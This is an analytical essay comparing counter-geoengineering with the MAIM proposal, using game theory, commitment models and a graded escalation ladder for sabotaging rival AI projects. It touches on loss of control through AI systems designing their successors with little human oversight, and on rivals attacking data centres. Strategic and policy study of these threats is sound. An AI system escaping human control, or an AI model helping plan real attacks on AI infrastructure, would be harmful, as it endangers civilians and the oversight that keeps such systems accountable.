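# Counter-geoengineering and the mutual sabotage of AI projects: how far the comparison holds

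## Solar geoengineering, superintelligence and the idea of blocking a rival's project

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting a small share of sunlight into space. One state could in principle do this for everybody, and a state that objected might try to cancel the effect by technical means, which is known as counter-geoengineering. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced a similar threat to AI policy in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They argued that rival powers would sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In both cases one actor's project affects the whole world, and a rival may be able to undo it.

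### Cooling the planet alone

The leading method of solar geoengineering imitates volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would carry sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it forms fine particles that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5 °C for a year or two (Weitzman 2015, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*). A deliberate layer of particles would block roughly 1 per cent of sunlight and work almost at once. Emission cuts work far more slowly, because much of the carbon dioxide already in the air stays there for centuries. Solar geoengineering would not stop the oceans from acidifying, however, and it might thin the ozone layer, shift regional weather and weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.

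Solar geoengineering is also cheap for something that changes a planet's temperature. Weitzman cites a cost of around eight billion dollars a year for offsetting this century's projected warming. Jeffrey Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at one to ten billion a year and the worldwide benefit at one to ten trillion a year by mid-century. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, give a higher estimate of tens of billions a year for a large programme, which a major economy could still afford.

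A low price may not put the technology within many states' reach. Weitzman thought that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could do it, if nobody opposed it. Horton and colleagues tested a deliberately extreme scenario, which they do not think sensible, of 1 °C of extra cooling by 2050. It would take one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year, between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft of a kind that does not yet exist, and secure airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. They count ten states able to develop such a fleet, of which only the United States and China would have the power to carry on against strong opposition. They regard whether either could stop the other as unknowable in the abstract. A slower or smaller programme would presumably be open to more states.

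No state has tried solar geoengineering. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that no outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles were under way and that two attempts to run them since 2010 had failed. Craig Martin and Scott Moore nonetheless expect the risk of one state acting alone to grow as the world warms, according to *It Only Takes One* (2025), a summary of their work in The Regulatory Review.

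Ordinary climate policy suffers from free riding. A state that cuts its emissions bears the cost while the benefit spreads over everyone, so each state waits for the others and together they cut too little. Cheap solar geoengineering creates the opposite problem, which Weitzman called the free-driver problem. Any capable state can add cooling and nobody can opt out of the result, so the state that wants the most cooling keeps adding it until it is satisfied, and all the others get more than they wanted.

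In his model, each state has a preferred amount of cooling and suffers a loss of λ for every unit too much and 1 − λ for every unit too little. λ exceeds 0.5 when too much cooling is worse than too little. Take λ = 0.7 and, as an invented example, five states that would like 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 °C of cooling. If nobody stops the state that wants the most, it cools by the full 1 °C, and the five losses total 1.96. The total would be 0.66 with no cooling and 0.56 at the best level, 0.2 °C. So this state, the free driver, can leave the group much worse off than no cooling would, even though four of the five states wanted some.

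Weitzman's remedy is to require a supermajority vote for every increase in cooling. In his model, this rule reaches the best outcome without any payments between states. With a 70 per cent threshold, four of the five states in the example would vote to go from zero to 0.2 °C. Only three would vote to go further, so the cooling would stop at 0.2 °C.

### Cancelling another state's cooling

A vote binds only the states that accept it. In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) asked what an opponent could do if a state went ahead with solar geoengineering anyway. It could try persuasion, shaming or trade sanctions, and then covert pressure such as cyber operations. If these failed, only military action would definitely stop the cooling, and against a great power that could start a general war. They also count action by a small coalition as unilateral,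 since a few states defying the majority would cause the same dispute.

Counter-geoengineering would give an opponent of solar geoengineering an option between protest and war. Parker and colleagues define it as "the use of technical means to negate the change in radiative forcing" that solar geoengineering causes. Radiative forcing is a change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. An opponent could neutralise the cooling by removing or disabling the reflective particles, or countervail it by releasing a warming agent and leaving the particles in place. Shooting down the aircraft that spread the particles does not qualify, because that is an act of war.

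A state might want this power because it fears that cooling would harm its own climate or take the pressure off emission cuts, two reasons mentioned in an August 2018 summary of the work in the science magazine Eos. Parker and colleagues conclude, partly from a simple two-move game, that any state able to make the threat credibly would hold an effective veto. A state planning to cool the climate would have to negotiate with that opponent over whether and how to proceed, and the opponent might, for instance, demand firm commitments on emissions first. The veto would work just as well against cooling that nearly every country wanted, and Parker and colleagues warn that a single state could use it for extortion.

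Nobody has built a counter-geoengineering capability, and the candidate substances exist only as calculations and sketches. Parker and colleagues call counter-geoengineering "a theoretical proposal", doubt that any decision-maker would find the threat worth carrying out, and hope that nobody develops the technology.

### Sabotage as the answer to superintelligence

The AI proposal starts with tools that states already have, such as spies, hackers and, in the extreme case, missiles. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to fear a rival's superintelligence for two reasons.

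One reason to block a rival's project is fear of domination. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They note that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances that the system was for peaceful purposes. The fear can do damage whether or not it is correct. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's) will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

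The other reason is loss of control, which would harm the developer along with everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja see this danger in an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. The resulting systems might be beyond any state's control, so even the developer's allies would have cause for alarm.

As of December 2026, nobody has built superintelligence. But AI systems write most of the leading laboratories' code, carry out a growing share of their research and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish research in which AI assists people from an intelligence recursion, which would be a further step.

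Fear makes sabotage likely only if rivals can reach each other's projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they easily can. Data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to go underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could restrict the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to close these gaps would fall behind its competitors. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it. Sabotage is the default condition in the sense that it doesn't require a treaty.

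The word "default" covers two claims, though. The first, that states would prepare to sabotage one another's projects, seems likely enough. The second, that these preparations would produce a stable deterrent, needs a separate argument. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the starting point as "unstructured preemption", with each state ready to strike when it feels threatened. They recommend MAIM's further measures (an understood escalation ladder, talks about red lines, inspections) to turn that into steadier deterrence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece by proponents of MAIM, says the regime will become the default once nations recognise the possibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the same two motives for sabotage but goes only as far as "it may be a default", and makes stability depend on whether each side can see and reach the other's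 projects. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting advanced AI development, asked why nobody had yet seen any sabotage beyond export controls if it is the natural response, but left the question open.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means making an action less attractive, either by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial, as MIRI defines it, makes the action more likely to fail. The standard example is arming an ally so that it can repel an invasion. Deterrence by punishment imposes a separate penalty, such as economic sanctions after an invasion, so that the aggressor ends up worse off even if it succeeds.

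MIRI classes MAIM as mainly denial, because the threatened attack falls on the AI project itself. It becomes more like punishment at the top of the escalation ladder, where attacks would hit targets unrelated to AI. Parker and colleagues use the term "veto" rather than "denial", but counter-geoengineering fits the definition of denial well, because the cooling state spends its money and the planet does not stay cool. Neutralising is the purest case. Countervailing is a little less pure because it adds its own warming effects to the climate.

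A small formula shows what each kind of threat has to achieve. Suppose a project costs *c*, brings a gain *G* if it survives, and survives with probability *p*. Suppose too that a punishment *P* follows with probability *r*. The expected payoff from trying is

*pG* − *c* − *rP*.

Denial lowers *p*, while punishment raises *rP*. With denial alone, a state that cares only about the average result will try whenever *p* exceeds *c*/*G*.

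The two cases differ widely when rough numbers are used. AI Impacts estimates the net benefit of solar geoengineering to a large country at about ten billion dollars a year, on top of a cost of one to ten billion. On those figures *c*/*G* lies between about a tenth and a half, so counteraction that worked nine times in ten would be enough to deter a country, and a much lower success rate might be too. Nobody has a comparable estimate for superintelligence. If a state believed that superintelligence was worth a thousand times the money needed to build it, sabotage would have to succeed more than 999 times in 1,000. This calculation appears in neither literature, but MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about MAIM without numbers, arguing that sabotage would probably only delay a project and that delay seems too weak a deterrent when the prize is world dominance. On the other side, MIRI notes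 that leaders are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment may put them off a gamble that looks good on average.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object to MAIM on related grounds. They point out that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races on, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, would have a reason to prefer less dangerous methods than an intelligence recursion, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a fair answer if the aim is to slow a rival down. If the aim is to stop one, they have conceded a good deal, although they also doubt that any state would press on at all costs against the full response they describe.

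MAIM's name echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), which relies on the threat of punishment. Even if a first strike destroys its targets, the attacker still suffers a devastating reply. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster and AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford sets out several conditions for this: the retaliatory strike almost certainly gets through, the weapons sit inert until someone launches them, and both sides understand the situation.

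*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic into an equation. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it does not, and *I* a fixed cost of acting. If waiting means survival, a state strikes only when it values victory at more than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the threshold is 102 if the chance of disarming the enemy is 50 per cent, and 10,000 if it is one per cent. A secure second strike therefore makes attack irrational for almost any prize. On the paper's assumptions, an AGI race has no such safeguard. A winner that keeps control of its system dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot retaliate, and a winner that loses control ruins both.

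A threat to retaliate once the rival has finished is then worthless, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept this. "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation," they write. In their account it depends on preemption. States disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, and the risk of disruption can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and describe the comparison with MAD as a teaching device. The objection that MAIM has no second strike therefore fails. But the saboteur has to recognise the danger and act while the project can still be stopped, which a nuclear power with a secure arsenal does not have to do.

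Parker and colleagues also see limits to the nuclear analogy, for a different reason. Like a nuclear arsenal, a counter-geoengineering capability could influence other states without being used. But a single flight would have no detectable effect on the global climate. Cooling and counteraction would both build up over months or years, so negotiators would have time that leaders in a nuclear crisis may not get.

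### How far the two situations match

In 2023, two years before MAIM was named, AI Impacts published a case study by Heninger that compared geoengineering with AI research. Among the similarities it lists are that one actor could do something with global consequences, that the possible benefits far exceed the direct cost, and that governance is unclear or absent. It explores why states leave a tempting technology alone, but does not discuss what a rival might do to stop them. No published work seems to compare counter-geoengineering with MAIM, so any claim that a result about cooling carries over to AI is an inference and should not be attributed to Parker and colleagues.

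Horton and colleagues expect the United States and China to decide whether large-scale cooling happens, and MIRI treats the same two governments as the parties to MAIM, each threatening the other. The free-driver problem, in which the state that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone, also has a close counterpart in the fear of losing control of AI. If one state's reckless project could end in disaster for everyone, the state most willing to gamble sets the risk for the rest.

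The comparison works less well for the fear of domination. In Weitzman's model, the free driver harms other states by cooling the planet more than they want, but it gains no power over them. The following year, those states can still object and, in principle, counteract the cooling. A state that won sole control of superintelligence might be able to prevent anyone from objecting to its actions or counteracting them.

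## Who moves last: the basic deterrence game

Parker and colleagues argue that counter-geoengineering could work as a veto, and they support this claim with a game in which two states make one decision each. State A would gain from cooling the planet, and state B would lose. A decides whether to cool, and B sees that decision before choosing whether to counteract it. Each state knows the other's preferences, and neither can commit to a choice in advance.

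### Why A holds back

*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) gives numerical payoffs for this game and tests what happens when the order of moves changes. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B does nothing | B counteracts |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| A cools | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes for each state, so −2 is worse than −1 but not twice as bad.

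Such a game can be solved by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and working back. If A has cooled the climate, B gets −2 by putting up with it and −1 by counteracting, so it counteracts. If A has done nothing, B gets −2 by counteracting and 0 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. A can work this out beforehand, so it is choosing between −1 for cooling and 0 for doing nothing. It therefore leaves the climate alone, and B never has to carry out its threat.

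Parker and colleagues list three conditions for this result. A must prefer unopposed cooling to no cooling. B must prefer counteracting the cooling to putting up with it. Both must prefer an untouched climate to one in which A cools and B counteracts. B's condition can hold even if counteracting costs B far more than cooling costs A, as long as it costs B less than the harm it prevents. The result also requires B to be content to do nothing if A does nothing, a condition that the payoffs include but the list omits.

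### Changing the order

Heyen and colleagues next keep the same payoffs but let B move first. If B has started to warm the planet, A gets −2 by doing nothing and −1 by cooling, so it cools. If B has done nothing, A gets 0 by doing nothing and 1 by cooling, so it still cools. Since A cools whatever B does, B's best choice is to counteract. Both states end up with −1, when both could have had 0 by doing nothing.

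The same thing happens if the two states choose simultaneously. A does better by cooling whatever B does, and B's best reply to cooling is to counteract. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. Heyen and colleagues call the outcome a climate clash, in which one state cools, the other warms, and both incur costs.

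The order of moves matters because, with these payoffs, A prefers to cool whenever B's choice is fixed. A holds back in the original game only because its decision changes B's. If B has already acted, or must decide without seeing A's choice, A gains nothing by holding back. Heyen and colleagues conclude that the deterrent effect depends on B "having the last word".

They describe restraint as the unique Nash equilibrium when A moves first, which is slightly too strong. In another Nash equilibrium, B threatens to warm the planet even if A refrains, and A cools because it believes the threat. Backward induction rules this out, since B would not want to carry out the threat once A had refrained. Their conclusion about the order of moves is unaffected.

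Heyen and colleagues favour having A and B choose simultaneously, because B could release a warming agent before A had started to cool and because neither technology should get an advantage from the timing. This is reasonable for countervailing but, as they acknowledge, not for neutralising, because B cannot remove particles that A has not yet released. Simultaneous choice also seems too harsh on B, because cooling builds up slowly and B would probably see A's aircraft flying well before the planet had cooled much.

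B moves second, but not necessarily last. A could send up more particles the month after B removed the first batch. Parker and colleagues warn that both states might keep increasing their efforts in the hope that the other would back down. Their two-move game ends just after B's turn, which favors B.

Moving last doesn't always help B. Prompted by a reviewer, Heyen and colleagues change one payoff so that B gets 1 instead of −2 when it counteracts and A does nothing. B now wants a warmer planet even if A hasn't cooled it. If A refrains, B warms anyway and A gets −2. If A cools, B counteracts and A gets −1. So A cools even though B moves second, and the two clash in every order of play. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had acted.

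So B needs to pair its threat with a promise to hold back if A does. Otherwise, A has no reason to hold back.

### A saboteur's last word

Applying these results to AI is an inference. Sabotage resembles neutralising more than countervailing, because a state cannot wreck a project that its rival has not begun. The saboteur therefore moves second automatically, which should favour deterrence. But if completing the project gives the builder the kind of power that proponents of MAIM fear, the saboteur can act only before completion. The builder may also start again after an attack. The climate game includes neither possibility, so the AI version needs a third move.

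In a simple version, A first decides whether to build. B then sabotages the project or waits. Finally, A completes the project if it still can. The figures here are invented, but this time they stand for amounts. A loses 1 by building and gains 2 if it finishes the project. B loses 2 if A succeeds. B loses 1 by sabotaging the project, counting both the effort and the risk of escalation.

| Course of events | Sabotage comes in time | Sabotage comes too late |
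|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A builds, B waits, A completes | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| A builds, B sabotages | −1, −1 (project ends) | 1, −3 (A completes anyway) |

In the case where B can act in time, A will finish if B waits, because abandoning the work would leave A with a loss of 1. B therefore attacks, since sabotage gives it −1 and waiting gives it −2. A expects this and doesn't build. The payoffs and the result are the same as in the climate game.

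If B cannot act in time, it suffers the harm either way, and sabotage would only lower its payoff further. So B waits, and A builds and gets 1. B still moves second, but its move no longer affects the outcome.

Rebuilding has much the same effect as lateness. Suppose that B can destroy the project only once and A can then rebuild it for another 1. A cannot recover its first outlay, so it compares spending another 1 with a prize of 2, and rebuilds. A ends with 0 and B with −3. B would have done better not to strike, so it never does, and A builds. If B can strike after every attempt, rebuilding would only add to A's losses, so deterrence returns. On these figures, the outcome depends on which state could make the last effective move, not on how many rounds of attack and repair are possible.

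This is a serious problem for the milder kinds of sabotage. MIRI points out that a developer whose training run has been corrupted can restart it or return to the last sound version. A single covert attack of that sort therefore leaves the developer with the last move.

B might attack anyway if it valued delay, for example because delay gave it time to catch up. In the rebuilding example, A would then break even, and a somewhat larger prize would make it build. Hendrycks and Khoja value delay because they want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify more reliably. For that purpose, B's attacks can be worth making even if none is final.

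How long B can still move last depends on the speed of an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis, a critic to whom Hendrycks and Khoja reply, thinks it could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. They add that if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, states could agree on earlier red lines. MIRI thinks the start of fully automated research is about the latest point at which a rival could act.

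*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, points out that a rival would have no time to react if AI advanced too fast, while the leader might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking if progress were too slow. Delaney expects a pace between these, with progress over months to years giving China time to notice an American project and respond.

Two formal models suggest that the time a rival has to respond is not fixed. In the two-country game of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower's response window equals the catch-up time minus the implementation delay, and it shrinks as computing power grows. The deadline may come even sooner if a leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms rather than states. When new capabilities take longer to become visible,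 a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break a shared slowdown. A state that could stop its rival today might therefore lose that ability even if it makes no mistakes.

### When both sides want the prize

In the climate game, A wants cooling and B does not. B has no project for A to attack, and it would be happy if neither state did anything. Under MAIM, each state can threaten the other's project, and each may want to stop its rival's project and finish its own.

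Several models of AI competition start with these identical aims. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In a RAND model, states weigh the advantage of being first against the risks when deciding whether to speed up AGI. The simplest version of such a race is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race. It has the same payoffs as the altered climate game: 0 each if both pause, 1 for racing alone, −2 for pausing alone and −1 each if both race.

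The fear of losing control could change this. If it pulled the value of winning alone below 0, a state that knew its rival was pausing would prefer to pause too, though it would still race against a rival that raced. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint is a possible equilibrium in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* looks for the levels of cost at which each combination of racing and pausing serves the states' own interests.

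*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a gloomier result. Under its assumptions, a state does not reduce the chance of catastrophe by waiting, so the expected size of the disaster, however large, does not affect when a state deploys its system.

The prospect of timely sabotage could help here, because it makes one state's restraint depend on the other's. Each state would be A in one three-stage game and B in another. If each could stop the other in time, neither would gain by building, and both would get 0. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case for deterrence, accepting that slowing an adversary is a central goal of racing but arguing that mutual deterrence slows both sides.

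But sabotage is also useful to a state that is racing. A government that damages its rival's data centres while expanding its own gains from both. This is the nearest AI equivalent to the altered climate game in which B profits from acting even when A refrains. A would then have little reason to hold back, because its restraint would not stop B from building.

Delaney thinks that China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But he expects that a China worried enough to attack would accept limits on its own development in exchange for an American slowdown. This expectation seems right if China fears loss of control, but it is less convincing if China fears domination, since that fear also gives it a reason to want superintelligence for itself.

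The only evidence of how this might happen comes from exercises. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides continued more slowly. MIRI's analyst had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyber operations or even physical strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, as the analyst says, and players don't face the consequences of a real strike. Still, the results look much more like the climate clash than the deterrence Parker and colleagues describe.

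The original climate game may fit a weaker rival better. Delaney observes that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it cannot otherwise compete. A state with little hope of building superintelligence may well do best if nobody builds it. It also has less to offer A in return for holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

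### Commitments by either side

Parker and colleagues rule out commitments in their game but discuss what would happen if states could make them. B might commit to counteracting, and A might commit to cooling before B could make its commitment. Under the published payoffs, B doesn't need to commit, because it already prefers to counteract once A has cooled.

A commitment becomes useful when the threat would hurt B too much to carry out. Suppose B's payoff when both states act is −3 instead of −1. B would now put up with the cooling, and A, knowing this, would cool. If B could irrevocably commit to counteracting if A cooled, A would hold back again. The commitment must be conditional, because if B simply starts warming, it has moved first, and A's best reply is to cool.

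A can use the same tactic. If A makes its cooling irrevocable before B has made any commitment, and B faces −3, B can no longer deter A and will give in. This fails under the original payoffs, where B counteracts anyway. If both states bind themselves without knowing that the other has done so, neither can back out of the clash.

In the AI game, A has a better option than binding itself to build. It could promise to retaliate against sabotage, which would give A the last move again. Delaney lists this among the policies for people who would rather see the United States race than give in to MAIM. With the invented figures, sabotage is worse for B than waiting if retaliation lowers B's payoff by more than 1. But B might not believe the promise, because carrying it out could mean war between nuclear powers after the project had already been lost.

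Much depends on that extra move in Delaney's forecast. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it delays the American project by at least six months. He also gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, the three estimates come to about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, and he calls them "largely independent" only as an approximation. Parker and colleagues' game has no counterpart to the third estimate, because it ends before A can respond.

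A could also try to make B less afraid of its success. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might commit itself not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. In the three-stage game, such a promise would reduce the loss B expects from waiting. Suppose B would lose 2 only if A abused its advantage. Since B loses 1 for certain if it sabotages, it would wait as long as it thought abuse less likely than not, even if it did not fully trust A. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival that already doubts whether decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, may need only a little more reassurance.

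Patell and Guest's harder case is a rival that is certain the United States will gain such an advantage. They consider "tying hands", which means increasing the penalty for breaking a promise, for instance by making the promise in public. To convince a rival, the penalty would have to exceed what even a very aggressive government could gain by breaking its word. Otherwise that government could feign restraint until its system was ready. Penalties that look heavy today might also mean little to a state with overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims might change. For this reason, they also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible to abuse the advantage. These would address the problem more directly, but many possible mechanisms depend on technology that has not been developed.

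### What the players must know

Parker and colleagues assume "perfect information", which they take to include A's knowledge of B's intentions. Game theorists usually separate the requirement that B see A's move from the requirement that A know B's preferences. In AI, B may see A's project so poorly that it misses advances or sabotages needlessly, the two dangers that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes. But even with a full view of the project, B would fail to deter A if A misjudged what B was willing to do.

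A may have good reason to doubt B's resolve. Parker and colleagues note that a state with no interest in counteracting might threaten it anyway if it thought the other state would back down. Delaney similarly argues that because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, American leaders might mistake a real threat over AI for a bluff.

B may also see less danger than the model assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but doubts that they would do so over superintelligence. Policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and the leading candidates for such a conflict, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. In the game's terms, B would put its loss from waiting below 2 and might put the cost of sabotage well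 above 1. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree that policymakers would dismiss the danger. They say that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes, and that one should assume Chinese analysts do too.

States can correct some of these misjudgements by signalling. Parker and colleagues describe signalling through statements, gestures and the visible build-up of equipment, but warn that the other side may find it hard to tell resolve from posturing, and that brinkmanship could result. Delaney suggests that B could show it was serious by escalating gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. B would probably have time for this in the climate case, but in the AI case A can get closer to finishing while B is still giving warnings.

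## What it takes to neutralise a rival's project

The game between A and B assumes that B can cancel A's cooling. No such technology exists, so Parker and colleagues had to work out which methods might be possible and which of those a government could credibly threaten to use. They were considering only the atmosphere, but their conditions are also a rough test for the sabotage of AI projects.

### Removing the particles or warming the planet

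Sulphur forms acidic droplets in the stratosphere, so a state could try to neutralise them by spraying a base, a chemical that reacts with acid to form a salt. This would help only if the salt reflected less sunlight than the droplets or fell out of the air sooner. The state could instead release a substance that makes the particles clump together and sink. Parker and colleagues also consider sending aircraft to follow the rival's fleet and treat each plume before it disperses. That might work better than treating particles that have already spread around the world, but tailing another state's aircraft would be risky.

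One candidate for countervailing is difluoromethane, a greenhouse gas that stays in the air for about five years and does little damage to the ozone layer. Another is a cloud of tiny solid particles with a metal coating less than ten nanometres thick. These would let sunlight in but send the planet's heat back down, much as window coatings do in cold countries. Engineers could choose to some extent how long the particles stayed aloft, which they can't do with a gas.

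Countervailing works against any kind of solar geoengineering because it only has to offset the total effect. A neutralising method usually has to be chosen for the agent it targets. A base, for example, would do nothing to particles that aren't acidic. Clumping is an exception, since it could in theory work on any particle in the stratosphere.

Parker and colleagues nevertheless expect neutralising to be the better strategy. It could in principle undo the original intervention exactly, whereas a warming agent always brings new effects, so neutralising leaves less room for error and miscalculation. Other states might also think it less hostile to undo an intervention than to push the climate the opposite way. Parker and colleagues offer this argument as a hypothesis, and the point about hostility is its weakest part, because a government that had spent billions on cooling might be just as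 angry whichever way B got rid of it.

### When a threat to counteract is believable

Parker and colleagues suggest three conditions that a method must meet before anyone would take the threat seriously:

- It costs little compared with the damage that the threatening state expects from the cooling.
- Its side effects on health and the environment are acceptable.
- It stays in the atmosphere for about as long as the cooling agent, or for less time.

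As in the two-move game, a threat of counteraction can make sense even if counteraction costs more than cooling. If A spends five billion dollars a year on cooling and B expects 100 billion in damage, B could credibly threaten to spend 20 billion on counteraction, four times A's budget. The ratio between the two costs matters more when states bargain over a treaty. The condition on side effects is stricter, because a method that risked mass casualties would probably deter nobody, however cheap it was.

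Sulphur hexafluoride shows why duration matters. It is a far more potent greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, so a small amount could cause a lot of warming. But it stays in the atmosphere for more than 3,000 years, while the particles from a large volcanic eruption cool the planet for only a year or two. If A gave in and grounded its aircraft, its cooling would soon fade, but B's warming would continue for millennia. B would have to live in that climate too, and it could not offer to reverse the warming as part of a deal. Parker and colleagues compare large-scale use of the gas to an irreversible "doomsday device".

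They do not apply the condition very strictly. They still list difluoromethane as a candidate, although it would outlast sulphur particles by several years, and elsewhere they seem satisfied with a lifetime of a decade rather than a century. A substance that made the particles sink would presumably meet the condition more easily, since much of it would fall with them.

### The sabotage ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a threatening AI project on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, which spoils the work without revealing who did it or even that anyone did. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The highest rung is wider hostilities, including large-scale attacks on many sites and threats to targets unrelated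 to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they want rivals to discuss the ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something bigger.

Applying the three climate conditions to this ladder is an inference, and the gradings are rough.

| Rung | Cost to the saboteur | Side effects | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Low | Few | Permanent if the spy copies the model |
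| Covert sabotage | Low if nobody finds out | Mostly limited to the project | Until the developer repairs the damage |
| Open cyberattack | Higher, with some risk of reprisal | May interrupt civilian services | Usually until repair, but some data may be gone |
| Physical attack | Very high between nuclear powers | Possible deaths and loss of civilian services | Months or years |
| Wider hostilities | Possibly more than the harm averted | Possibly mass casualties | Could outlast any AI project |

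The two lowest rungs do best. They are also the least likely to stop a determined developer, and espionage alone stops nothing.

The cost condition is hard to apply because states may disagree so much about the stakes. If B believes a rival's superintelligence would end B's independence, almost any consequence of stopping it is small by comparison, and the condition rules out very little. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would reason this way. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear war. In that case physical attack fails the condition, and some cyberattacks may too.

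The side effects of attacking a data centre depend on what else it is used for and where it is. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that the same data centres often do both military and civilian work, so an attack on one can disrupt a wide range of civilian services. A data centre may also be in a neutral country, which would then be attacked over someone else's project. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to limit the harm by putting large data centres far from cities and by using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

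Developers are already choosing rural sites for data centres for commercial reasons. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, 67 per cent of planned new facilities in the United States are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, and a proposed campus in Utah would have its own gas pipeline and power station. An attack on a rural site should kill fewer people and cause fewer blackouts than an attack in a city. It could still cut off users hundreds of miles away if the site served customers as well as training new models.

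Every rung short of war easily meets the duration condition if the condition is read literally, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can keep forever, and hardly any damage could outlast it. The condition makes sense in the climate case partly because the cooling agent also wears off, so A has to keep sending up particles and B can keep removing them at the same pace. A finished AI model needs no such renewal, so brief sabotage may not be enough, and how long it would delay a project is a separate problem.

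### What counter-geoengineering was meant to replace

Parker and colleagues define counter-geoengineering to exclude attacks on A's aircraft. Even when B's aircraft follow A's and treat the plumes, they act on particles A has already released into shared air, not on A's fleet or bases.

An unfinished AI project consists of chips, code, data and people, nearly all inside buildings that belong to A or its companies. It has no equivalent of the plume, so B cannot disable it without interfering with those components. Under Parker and colleagues' classification, a missile strike on a data centre falls in the same category as shooting down the aircraft. They put espionage and cyber operations in a different category, "gray zone" measures, which go beyond normal diplomacy but do not involve regular armed forces. Counter-geoengineering was attractive because it offered a further option before military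 action.

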